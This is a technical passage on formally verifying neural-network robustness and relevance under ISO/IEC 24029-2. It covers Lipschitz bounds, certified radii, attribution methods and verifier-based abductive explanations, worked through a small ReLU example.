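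For a network with one output, the Lipschitz constant is the largest size of its gradient in the domain. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, states that if distance is measured in the p-norm, the gradient's size is measured in the q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. When distance is the largest coordinate change (p = ∞), the size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries (q = 1). In the example network, this sum is 2 in every region except the one where the gradient is zero. The global constant is therefore 2, but the local constant within 0.3 of (−2, 0) is 0 because neither neuron is active there.

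A large network has too many regions to list, so the usual shortcut is to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant and multiply the bounds. ReLU never increases a difference, so its constant is 1. The first layer of the example computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. If each coordinate changes by at most r, either result can change by up to 2r, so this layer's constant is 2. The output layer subtracts one neuron from the other, so its constant is also 2. The product is 4, which is twice the network's true constant.

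The product is too large because no single change of input produces the worst case for both neurons, which is also why interval arithmetic gave loose bounds on f. These errors multiply across layers, so if each of ten layers contributed a factor of 2, the bound would be about 1,000 times too large.

With straight-line distance, the same calculation happens to be exact. Each of the two layers then has a constant of √2, and the product of these constants is 2, which is also the length of the longest gradient, (0, 2). The bound is exact because the first layer stretches changes in every direction by √2, including those that the second layer then stretches most.

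Semidefinite methods keep track of more than a layer's worst case. The best known, LipSDP, comes from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). It uses the fact that when a neuron's sum changes, ReLU passes on some fraction of the change, between none and all of it. Let a and b be these fractions for the two neurons of the example. If x1 changes by d1 and x2 by d2, f changes by

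a·(d1 + d2) − b·(d1 − d2) = (a − b)·d1 + (a + b)·d2.

If neither d1 nor d2 is larger than r, f changes by at most |a − b|·r + (a + b)·r. This equals 2r times the larger of the fractions a and b, so it never exceeds 2r. The resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2, which is its true value. For a large network, LipSDP searches for a good bound with a semidefinite program, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, and usually measures straight-line distance.

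*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative polynomial-time method, but says deep and wide networks are too large for it. Its matrix grows with every layer. One remedy in the 2019 paper is to split the network into pieces and multiply their Lipschitz constants, which loosens the bound somewhat. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a later method, ECLipsE, processes the layers in sequence, and its memory use does not grow with depth.

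*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the approach to a chosen region of inputs. Its results remain strict upper bounds and approach the exact size of the gradient as the region shrinks. Local bounds suit Part 2 because a sensitivity criterion applies to a stated domain, and a global constant can greatly overestimate how much the output varies there. Around (−2, 0), the global constant of 2 only limits the change in f to 0.6 within a distance of 0.3, although f does not change there.

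Lipschitz constants can be computed exactly for small networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan, 2020) expresses the problem as a mixed-integer program for networks with one output on polyhedral domains. The program works with distances measured in either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ1 norm. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists later exact methods, including several based on branch-and-bound, but their running time can grow exponentially.

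There are good reasons to doubt that anyone will find a fast way to compute a network's exact Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved that the problem is NP-hard for the Euclidean norm, even for ReLU networks with two layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extended this result to the other common norms. It also showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact algorithm's running time can be bounded by a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of inputs. For three layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the Lipschitz constant within a fixed factor, however large.

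Unless P = NP, these results rule out a fast method that is accurate for every network, but they don't prevent a developer from building a network whose Lipschitz constant is easy to compute.

### Estimates from samples

Sampling gradients takes much less computation than bounding them. CLEVER, a method from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), computes the gradient at random points around an input and fits a distribution from extreme value theory to the largest gradient norms. It uses the upper end of that distribution as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.

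An estimate of this kind can be too low, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* warns. The network g is steep on only one thirtieth of the square around (2, 1). With 50 random points, there is an 18% chance that none falls in the steep part. Every sampled gradient would then be zero, so no distribution fitted to them could recover the true constant of 20.

The Part 3 draft nevertheless includes a method of this type, which evaluates robustness by estimating a local Lipschitz constant with extreme value theory. ISO/IEC suggests it for both stability and sensitivity, but only for comparing models, and advises against using the result "in isolation as an absolute assessment". That caution is justified, and it means such an estimate can't show that a network meets a sensitivity threshold under Part 2.

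### From a constant to a certificate

A Lipschitz constant can prove that a decision is stable. At (2, 1), f is 2, so its margin above the threshold of 1 is 1. An input at distance r can lower f by at most L·r, so the decision cannot change as long as L·r is below the margin. This gives

certified radius = margin / L.

With L = 2, the certified radius is 1/2 = 0.5, which is also the true radius. With the product bound of 4, it is 0.25, the same limit that interval arithmetic gave. Both results are sound, but the looser bound certifies only half the true radius. The radius around (0, 2) depends on the norm because the formula divides the margin by the size of the gradient. The margin there is 1, and the gradient (1, 1) has size 2, 1.41 or 1 depending on the norm, so the radius is 0.5, 0.71 or 1.

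With several classes, the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. If each score can change by at most L·r, the gap can shrink by at most 2L·r, so the radius is the gap divided by 2L. For Euclidean distance, Brau and colleagues divide the gap by √2·L instead, because L then limits the combined change of all scores, including the top two. Bounding the difference between two scores directly can give a larger radius. If the example network's scores for "yes" and "no" are f and 1, dividing by 2L gives a radius of only 0.25, because the formula allows for a change in the second score even though that score is constant.

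A large margin does not prove that a network is robust unless a Lipschitz constant is also known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. In an ordinary ResNet-56, the margin is 10.2 but falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance. For a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius around that photograph is about 0.24.

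### Current certificates and their scale

The best results come from networks designed for this kind of certification. If every layer's constant is exactly 1, their product is also 1, and certification takes a single run of the network. Layers with orthogonal weight matrices have a constant of 1 for straight-line distance, because they rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained such networks with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems had 32 million or fewer.

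The table gives the share of test images that the networks classified correctly, and the share also certified as robust to changes within a Euclidean distance of 36/255 (about 0.14).

| Images | Parameters | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

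The certified shares for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are about 23 and 13 percentage points above those of Leino and colleagues in 2021, a considerable improvement. But the distance is small, allowing one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 of 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 0.65 of a level each. At a distance of 1, a separately trained ImageNet network was certified robust on 22.4% of the images and classified 41.0% correctly.

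A verifier that bounds the margin directly is usually the better choice for a network that was not designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports results for networks trained with and without a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. The networks trained without the penalty are harder for Lipschitz certificates and for the earlier verifier SDP-CROWN, but the paper's method certified a useful share of inputs on all of them. On the networks trained with the penalty, it improved verified accuracy over SDP-CROWN by 2–11.5%.

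Transformers with standard attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant, because these layers multiply functions of the input together and their slopes grow without limit as the inputs grow. Part 2 recommends bounding a domain's attributes, and on a bounded set of inputs a finite local constant normally exists, though it may be too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

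A certificate also depends on how accurately its Lipschitz constant is computed. Power iteration approaches a layer's norm from below, so stopping early inflates the certified radius, whereas the newer Gram iteration approaches it from above. Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt saves time by training in reduced precision, which makes the validity of its constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If each of 32 layers had a constant of 1.01 instead of the assumed 1, the product would be about 1.37, and every certified radius would be 37% too large. Even a correct constant applies only to the network computed in exact real arithmetic. Murray points out that the program that runs is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding makes its output jump.

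### Where sensitivity and stability differ

Suppose a developer multiplies f by 1,000 and raises the decision threshold from 1 to 1,000. Every input still receives the same decision, so the network is as stable as before. But its Lipschitz constant rises from 2 to 2,000, and its output width around (2, 1) rises from 1.2 to 1,200. The certified radius stays at 1,000/2,000 = 0.5, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant grow by the same factor.

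Dividing f and its threshold by 1,000 instead lowers the constant to 0.002, but the decision still changes at (2, 0.5). Sensitivity alone therefore does not determine whether a classifier is stable. Two classifiers can meet all of Part 2's conditions for a comparison even though their scores are on different scales, and comparing their sensitivities then gives no information about their decisions. Comparing certified radii avoids this problem.

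A classifier's label is not a suitable output for this measure. Brau and colleagues note that a classifier with more than one possible label cannot be Lipschitz, because its label jumps at the decision boundary. Lipschitz results for classifiers always refer to the scores.

In regression, the output has a physical meaning, so anyone who rescales it must also change the units of the threshold. Stability and sensitivity can then become the same query. In its closed form, stability means that the variation is under a threshold, and a sensitivity criterion also sets a threshold on variation. If both use the same domain, δ and measure of variation, a network that passes one also passes the other. The Airbus researchers who checked the predicted stresses in an aircraft called their property local stability, but they could equally have presented it as sensitivity, which Part 2 especially recommends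 for regression.

What remains is a difference in paperwork, since only a stability criterion has to define its output value space.

ISO/IEC adds that for regression and interpolation, a sensitivity criterion often allows "a direct proof against a ground truth", but does not say how. Meeting a sensitivity threshold is not enough to prove accuracy, because a network that always outputs 100 has no variation and can still be wrong everywhere. One possible method combines measurements with Lipschitz constants. Suppose the true quantity near (2, 1) is 1.8·x2 + 0.2, but an engineer knows only that it changes by at most 1.8 per unit of distance. The engineer divides the square into 36 smaller ones with sides of 0.1, measures the quantity at the centre of each and finds that f is off by at most 0.05 at these points. Every other input is within 0.05 of a measured one. Over that distance, f can change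 by 0.1 and the true quantity by 0.09, which proves that the error is at most 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.24 anywhere in the square. The actual maximum error is 0.06.

### The note on informative changes

A note to the definition of sensitivity contradicts the definition's evident purpose. The published note says that a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", whereas the 2022 draft described sensitivity as "responding to change when input change is informative".

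This looks like an editing error. In the published note on stability, "less likely" is correct because the changes there are noise. An editor probably rewrote both notes on the same pattern and left "less" in the sensitivity note, which needed "more". Under a literal reading of that note, a network's failure to notice a pedestrian entering the picture would count as sensitivity. An assessor should follow the definition rather than the note.

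The Part 3 draft describes sensitivity as an ability "to produce outputs within a certain neighborhood" when the inputs vary, or alternatively as the variation of the model's confidence. Under the first description, a model is more sensitive when its output varies less, which is the opposite of Part 2's definition. "Highly sensitive" could therefore be praise under one part and criticism under the other, so a report should give the measured variation and the threshold instead.

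A threshold of variation doesn't test even what the 2022 wording describes, because it limits all changes in the output, including those the network should make. The draft's two notes instead described two desirable qualities, ignoring noise and responding to information, and a network could have both.

### Networks that ignore changes they should notice

The example network's output does not depend on x1 near (2, 1). Suppose the correct answer is "no" whenever x1 is above 2.2. Then the correct answer at (2.25, 1) is "no", but the network outputs "yes". The proof that the decision holds within 0.3 of (2, 1) remains valid, and here it guarantees the wrong answer at (2.25, 1).

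Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that image classifiers can give the same output for images that look different. They built an invertible network, one that can be run backwards from its final values to the image. Some of those values are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores of one image with the ignored values of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. The network was about as accurate as common classifiers of the time. For an ordinary ResNet-152, a search produced pictures that looked like one image but had nearly the same scores as another.

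These changes were large, so proofs for small balls around test images don't cover them. But the same failure can occur inside a certified ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits until people read them as a different digit, without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. Their automated method looked for a similar image of another digit, shifted or rotated it slightly to match, and changed the original to look more like it. They also altered some images by hand. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit.

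| Largest change per pixel | Automated attack succeeded | Manual attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One published network had a certificate for 87% of the test images at a limit of 0.4, which guaranteed that no change within the limit would alter its correct answer. It agreed with the labellers on 60% of the images altered by the automated attack and 12% of those altered by the manual one. The certificates were mathematically correct, but they covered images whose correct label had changed, so keeping the old answer was an error. More robust models also disagreed with the labellers more often. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, likewise found that classifiers trained to be robust within a norm were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the correct label but not the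 classifier's answer.

This is the reverse of the case of the ambiguous digits, where verifiers refuted a stability claim although the network's new answer was acceptable. In both cases, the domain contains inputs whose expected answer differs from that of the original input. A smaller ε would exclude them, but it would also exclude harmless changes of the same size, such as a slight shift of the whole digit. Tramèr and colleagues show that if some label-changing alterations are smaller under the norm than harmless ones, no ε avoids both kinds of error.

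A formula for the draft's intended meaning has to say which changes are informative. Jacobsen and colleagues do this with an oracle, a function o that gives the correct answer for each input. A change is informative if it alters o(x) and noise if it does not. For a classifier, the draft's notes on stability and sensitivity then combine into

for every x and x′ in D, class(x) = class(x′) exactly when o(x) = o(x′).

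A network that satisfies this formula groups the inputs as the correct answers do, though it may give the groups different names. Verifying the property would therefore require a formula for the correct answer on the whole domain, and nobody has one for images. Replacing the oracle with a better measure of distance does not help. With a distance under which inputs with the same label are always closer than inputs with different labels, one could classify any input by its nearest labelled neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

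An engineer who knows only that a rise of 0.2 in x2 is informative can still use a tool to check that it always raises f by at least 0.3. The example network passes around (2, 1), where f rises by 0.4, and fails around (−2, 0), where f does not change. This check sets a minimum response, which Part 2 does not rule out, because it requires "sensitivity thresholds" without saying that they have to be upper limits. The Part 3 draft contains a similar test for a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The assessor adds a positive phrase to the text and checks that the program's confidence in "positive" rises, or at least does not fall by more than a set amount.

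## Relevance, attribution and formal explanation

Clause 3 of ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines relevance as the "ordered relative importance of an input's impact on the output" compared with all other inputs. "Input" here means a single feature, such as one pixel or one sensor reading, rather than a whole image.

A relevance property holds if the features, sorted by their calculated impact on an output, satisfy an order that the developer requires. A relevance criterion extends this comparison to a domain. For a classifier, ISO/IEC gives the example of checking whether the most relevant pixels lie on a specific part of the object, such as the wheels of a vehicle. For a network that predicts events from a time series, an assessor can check whether the prediction follows a logic the developer accepts, such as an overheating alarm before an engine fault.

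ISO/IEC recommends relevance for tasks that a human could also do, because people should be able to understand and verify the justification for the output. Unlike stability and sensitivity, relevance can lead to debate among the experts who evaluate it, since two networks can have very different orderings that are both acceptable. The protocol for comparing networks should therefore include a way to resolve conflicts, such as a vote.

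The standard does not specify what the experts would vote on. An odd number of experts always reaches a decision if they vote on whether one network's ordering is acceptable, but may not if they vote on the required order itself. Suppose one expert ranks the parts of a vehicle as wheels, windows, number plate; a second as windows, number plate, wheels; and a third as number plate, wheels, windows. Two of the three then place the wheels above the windows, two place the windows above the number plate, and two place the number plate above the wheels, so no order has majority support.

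### From an ordering to a query

An attribution method gives each feature a score for its contribution to an output. If A_i(x) is the score of feature i at input x, the simplest translation of a relevance criterion is

for every x in D, A_i(x) > A_j(x).

A tool cannot check this until someone chooses the method A, and Part 2 allows "a variety of methods". Clause 6 comes closest to naming one when it mentions techniques that turn a piecewise linear network into an equivalent set of linear classifiers and interpret each classifier by the features that dominate its prediction. The table of regions for the example network is such a set, and the dominant feature in each region is presumably the one with the steepest slope. But the standard lists this approach among several verification techniques and does not tie it to relevance.

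In the wheels example, the assessor also needs a function W that marks the wheel pixels in every image of the domain D, because a pixel that shows a wheel in one photograph may show the road in another. The claim is then that, for every x in D, the k highest-scoring pixels lie in W(x). If D consists of rotations of one labelled photograph, the assessor can compute W by rotating the labels with the picture, but nobody has a formula for W that covers all vehicle photographs.

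### One network, opposite orderings

Suppose the example network's inputs range over a domain D, with x1 between −0.5 and 2 and x2 between 0.9 and 1.1. At (2, 1), where f is 2 and the decision is "yes", the common attribution methods produce different attributions.

The gradient is (0, 2) here, so x1 counts for nothing.

Integrated gradients start from a baseline, an input chosen to represent the absence of information. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by that feature's change from the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), both neurons are active along the whole line, so x1 scores 2·0 = 0 and x2 scores 1·2 = 2.

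Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among players. Here the players are the features, and each feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added, taken over every possible order. With a zero baseline, the outputs are f(0, 0) = 0, f(2, 0) = 0, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(2, 1) = 2. If x1 comes first, it adds 0 and x2 then adds 2. If x2 comes first, it adds 1 and x1 then adds 1. The averages are 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2.

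The popular tool SHAP approximates a different version, which averages the output over the possible values of each missing feature instead of setting it to zero. If all values in D are equally likely, the average output is 1.5493 when neither feature is known, 2 when only x1 = 2 is known, 1.55 when only x2 = 1 is known, and 2 when both are known. In this version, x1 receives 0.45 and x2 almost nothing.

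Variation over the domain measures how much the output changes when one feature varies across its range and the other is held fixed. Varying x1 alone takes f from 0.5 to 2, a change of 1.5. Varying x2 alone takes f from 1.8 to 2.2, a change of 0.4.

| Method | x1 at (2, 1) | x2 at (2, 1) | Does x2 rank above x1 for every x in D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient | 0 | 2 | no, they tie where x1 < x2 |
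| integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0 | 2 | yes, except where x1 = x2 and the gradient is undefined |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| Shapley values, average over D | 0.45 | 0.0003 | no |
| variation over D | 1.5 | 0.4 | no, x1 ranks above x2 everywhere |

The zero-baseline Shapley value of x2 exceeds that of x1 by exactly x2, which is at least 0.9 everywhere in D. But from any starting point in D, varying x1 alone can change f by at least 1.4, while varying x2 alone can change it by at most 0.4. An assessor could therefore prove that either feature is the more relevant one over the whole domain by choosing the method. The correspondence with Part 2 is exact once the method, its baseline and the required order are fixed, but these choices matter far more than the choice of norm usually does.

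A ranking can also change when the output barely changes. When the input moves from (1.01, 1) to (0.99, 1), f falls from 2 to 1.99, but the gradient changes from (0, 2) to (1, 1), so x2 no longer ranks above x1. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, note that a gradient describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood and that the gradients of large vision models are noisy. They also warn of confirmation bias, because an explanation that makes sense to people can still misrepresent how the model works.

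A feature's score also does not reliably predict what happens when the feature changes. At (2, 1), x1 has a Shapley value of 0.5 relative to the zero baseline, but small changes to x1 have no effect. Integrated gradients give x1 a score of 0, but lowering x1 to −0.5 changes the decision to "no".

Benchmarks have not settled which attribution method to use. Fel and colleagues compared their own method, EVA, with ten others on ImageNet photographs, using four criteria. Deletion measures how quickly the class score falls as one removes the highest-ranked parts of the image, and insertion measures how quickly it rises as one adds them. Fidelity measures how well the attributions match the effect of hiding groups of pixels, and robustness measures how easily changes confined to the important parts alter the decision. SmoothGrad was best on deletion, EVA on insertion, RISE on fidelity and Greedy-AS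 on robustness, so an assessor who wanted to justify a method by its benchmark results would first have to choose a criterion.

### Ranking features by verified bounds

EVA comes closer to the standard's wording than the gradient does, because it uses a verifier to cover a whole domain. It bounds the "adversarial overlap", the largest amount by which another class's score can exceed the current class's score anywhere in the domain. If the bound is negative, the decision cannot change within the domain. EVA then holds one feature at its current value, computes the bound again and takes the decrease as that feature's importance.

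In the example, suppose the score for "yes" is f and the score for "no" is always 1. The lowest f in D is 0.4, so the overlap is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With x1 held at 2, f is at least 1.8 and the overlap falls to −0.8, so the importance of x1 is 1.4. With x2 held at 1, f can still fall to 0.5 and the overlap is 0.5, so the importance of x2 is only 0.1. This gives a score for each feature, an order and a domain, as Part 2 requires. But the importance scores are specific to one reference input, because they depend on the values at which the features are held.

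The scores a tool reports can also differ from these exact values. With interval arithmetic, the overlap bounds are 1.7 for the whole domain, −0.8 with x1 held and 1.5 with x2 held, so the scores become 2.5 for x1 and 0.2 for x2. Each bound is sound, but the difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low, so an analysis that covers every perturbation can still produce a wrong ranking.

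An assessor can still prove the ranking. The first overlap is the same for both features, so x1 ranks above x2 exactly when holding x1 fixed leaves a smaller overlap than holding x2 fixed. The assessor has to use a verifier to prove that f is at least 1.8 when x1 stays at 2, and find one input with x2 = 1 where f is below 1.8. The input (−0.5, 1) is enough, because f is 0.5 there.

Fel and colleagues tested EVA on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.5 per pixel and scored the cells of a 12-by-12 grid instead of single pixels. With a combination of three bounding techniques, EVA's fidelity was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for the best alternative. With interval arithmetic alone, it was 0.22. They conclude that tighter bounds give better explanations, which holds for the tightest bounds. But one of the other techniques gave tighter bounds than interval arithmetic and scored slightly worse than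 it on all four criteria. Two assessors with different verifiers could therefore obtain different rankings for the same network. For ImageNet, Fel and colleagues estimated the ranges of an inner layer by sampling and applied the verifier only to the rest of the network, so the results are no longer guaranteed.

### Sets of features that guarantee the decision

Formal explanation replaces the scores with a set of features. An abductive explanation for the decision at x is a set S that guarantees the decision when its features keep their current values, whatever the other features do within D:

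for every x′ in D with x′_i = x_i for all i in S, class(x′) = class(x).

S must also be minimal, meaning that removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. Without this condition, the set of all features would always qualify.

At (2, 1) in the example, {x1} is the only abductive explanation, although x1 has a gradient of zero there. Holding x1 at 2 keeps f at 1.8 or more, so the answer is always "yes". Holding x2 at 1 is not enough, because x1 can fall to −0.5, where the answer is "no".

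The formula is a stability query on a smaller domain, in which the features in S are fixed. If the empty set already guarantees the decision, the stability criterion holds on all of D and the explanation contains no features. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) point out in *VeriX* that a meaningful explanation then requires larger perturbations. In their example, an MNIST image of a 0, every pixel was irrelevant to the decision when each could change by 1% of the brightness range. As they allowed larger changes, more pixels entered the explanation.

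A decision can have several explanations. Let x1 range from 0.2 to 2 and x2 from 0.6 to 1.2. Holding either feature at its value in (2, 1) now keeps f at 1.2 or more, but if both vary, they can reach (0.2, 0.6), where f is 0.8 and the answer is "no". So {x1} and {x2} are both minimal explanations. In other cases, the minimal sets differ in size, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes between explanations that fail if any feature is removed and explanations with the fewest features possible. The second kind is much harder to find, and the "optimal" explanations that VeriX computes are of the first kind.

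An abductive explanation corresponds more loosely to Part 2 because it sorts the features into two groups without ranking them within each group. Features in the explanation need not be more important than those outside it, as the two explanations {x1} and {x2} show. The wheels example still suggests a related claim that a verifier can check without any attribution method. The assessor holds the wheel pixels of a photograph fixed, lets all the others vary within D and asks for a proof that the answer is still "vehicle". That proof would show that the wheels are sufficient for the decision, whereas the ISO/IEC example concerns whether they rank highest.

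### How verifiers find the sets

VeriX goes through the features one at a time. It uses the verifier to check whether the decision still holds when the current feature varies together with those already released. If the verifier proves that it does, VeriX releases the feature too. Otherwise the feature joins the explanation, and any counterexample shows how changing it, along with the released features, can change the decision. On D, VeriX could release x2 first, since f stays at 1.8 or more. Releasing x1 as well fails at (−0.5, 1), so the explanation is {x1}.

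When there are several explanations, the order of this search determines which one it finds. On the second domain, the search returns {x2} if it tries x1 first and {x1} if it tries x2 first. Wu and colleagues therefore begin with the pixels that affect the network's confidence least when altered alone. For MNIST digits with changes of up to 5% per pixel, the explanations took an average of 175 seconds each and contained 181 of the 784 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. For traffic signs with changes of up to 0.5%, the averages were 357 pixels and 854 seconds. An incomplete verifier cut the MNIST time to 106 seconds but raised the size to 331 pixels, because VeriX has to keep every feature for which the verifier returns "unknown". The larger sets still guarantee the decision but may not be minimal.

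Faster methods that rely on sampling often return sets that do not guarantee the decision. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked the output of Anchors, a widely used sampling tool, on 100 images per dataset. Its sets were sufficient for 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

To speed up the formal search, Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave similarly and bound the error this causes. Any set that guarantees the decision in the smaller network also guarantees it in the original. If a set fails only because of the merging, the method splits some of the merged neurons and retries. The method reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for MNIST and from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds for traffic signs. The final explanations were the same as those of the ordinary search.

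*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, the successor to VeriX. VeriX+ tests groups of features together and splits a group when the test fails. In *FAME* (2026), Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues describe it as the best method before theirs, and as much faster than a 2023 method by Bassan and Katz that reuses earlier verification results. They object that all such searches need a good order for testing features, and that finding one requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation is supposed to reveal.

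FAME avoids a fixed order by using linear bound propagation. On D, this technique gives

f ≥ 0.59·x1 + 1.41·x2 − 0.65.

At (2, 1), the right-hand side is about 1.94, which leaves a margin of 0.94 above the decision threshold. Lowering x1 to −0.5 can reduce the bound by 1.48, which is more than the margin, but lowering x2 to 0.9 can reduce it by only 0.14. FAME therefore releases x2 and keeps x1. With many features, it releases as many as it can while keeping their combined reduction within the margin. This limit accounts for features that are harmless to release alone but not together, like the two in the second domain. FAME then recomputes the bounds on the smaller problem and tries again.

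The result is minimal only relative to these bounds, so Boumazouza and colleagues also ran VeriX+ on the remaining pixels. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time, when each pixel can change by up to 0.05 in the digits and 0.01 in the traffic signs.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
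| digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, but its explanations for the fully connected traffic-sign network are larger. The gain in speed is clearer. An explanation with more than a hundred pixels is still difficult for an expert to judge, and it covers only one image and one perturbation size.

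### The dispute over Shapley values

Abductive explanations also provide a test for attribution scores. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. This is a yes-or-no classification, unlike relevance in Part 2. They argue that Shapley values are misleading because an irrelevant feature can receive a higher score than a relevant one.

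Their example is a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. The only explanation consists of the second, third and fourth features, because holding them at 0 guarantees the output whatever the value of the first. The first feature is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value of 0.17 is larger in absolute terms than those of the other three, which are −0.12 each.

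Marques-Silva and Huang then examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 61.7% of the functions and had the highest score in 1.9%. A relevant feature received a score of zero in 11.9%. These percentages include every function where the problem occurs for at least one of its 16 inputs. Across all pairs of a function and an input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% (105,184 of 1,048,544). The calculation also gives every function equal weight, so it doesn't estimate how often the problem affects trained networks.

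Earlier that year, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had shown that such cases exist. A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), acknowledges that critics could point to other definitions of Shapley values or object that the counterexamples should come from complex classifiers used in practice. The first criticism is serious because two definitions gave opposite rankings for the example network.

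Later work extended the result to more kinds of model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) find the same kind of problem in regression models, including models with a finite Lipschitz constant. A sensitivity guarantee therefore doesn't make the scores trustworthy. But proving that such cases exist doesn't establish how common they are in practice, so the second criticism still partly holds.

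Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, attribute the problem to the quantity that SHAP divides among the features, the average output, and no longer to Shapley values themselves. One of their models has two features, each 0 or 1. With one choice of its parameter, it outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1, −2 when both are 0, and 2 when only the second is 1. At (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output. But fixing the first feature raises the average output from 0.5 to 1 if the second is not yet fixed, and lowers it from 1.5 to 1 if the second is already fixed. These changes cancel, so the first feature scores 0, while the second scores 0.5.

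Part of the dispute is about what "importance" means. In the decision tree, the first feature affects the average output, and its Shapley value measures that effect correctly. But the feature plays no part in guaranteeing the decision, which is what abductive explanations measure. The phrase "impact on the output" in Part 2 could refer to either. The Shapley value of zero in the two-feature model is harder to defend under the standard's wording, because changing the first feature from 1 to 0 changes the output, while changing the second does not.

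As a remedy, Marques-Silva and colleagues apply the Shapley formula to a different quantity, which is 1 if a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. An irrelevant feature then always scores 0. On D, this gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0 at (2, 1). These scores turn abductive explanations into a ranking of features, and a verifier could in principle decide whether each set guarantees the prediction. But a 28-by-28-pixel image has 2^784, or about 10^236, sets of pixels, so Marques-Silva and colleagues average over randomly chosen feature orders. They also check each set only against a sample of inputs, so the result is a statistical estimate rather than a proof over a domain.

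### "For the correct reasons"

ISO/IEC 24029-2 makes the ambitious claim that a relevance property determines whether the network's performance can be assured "for the correct reasons", and that if it can, the robustness of the system "can be justified and not just asserted".

The example network can pass a relevance check while relying on the wrong feature. Suppose an engineer knows that only x2 should influence the decision on D and therefore requires x2 to rank first. At (2, 1), the gradient, integrated gradients and the zero-baseline Shapley values all rank x2 first. But lowering x1 to −0.5 changes the answer to "no", so the decision also depends on x1, which should not matter.

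A correct ranking does not establish robustness either. At (2, 0.51), the gradient still ranks x2 first, but lowering x2 by 0.02 changes the decision. ISO/IEC's claim is reasonable only if relevance supplements a stability proof. Even then, the ranking shows where the influential pixels are, but not how the network uses them. If the highest-ranked pixels lie on the wheels, the network may have learned the shape of a wheel or only the shine of a hubcap.

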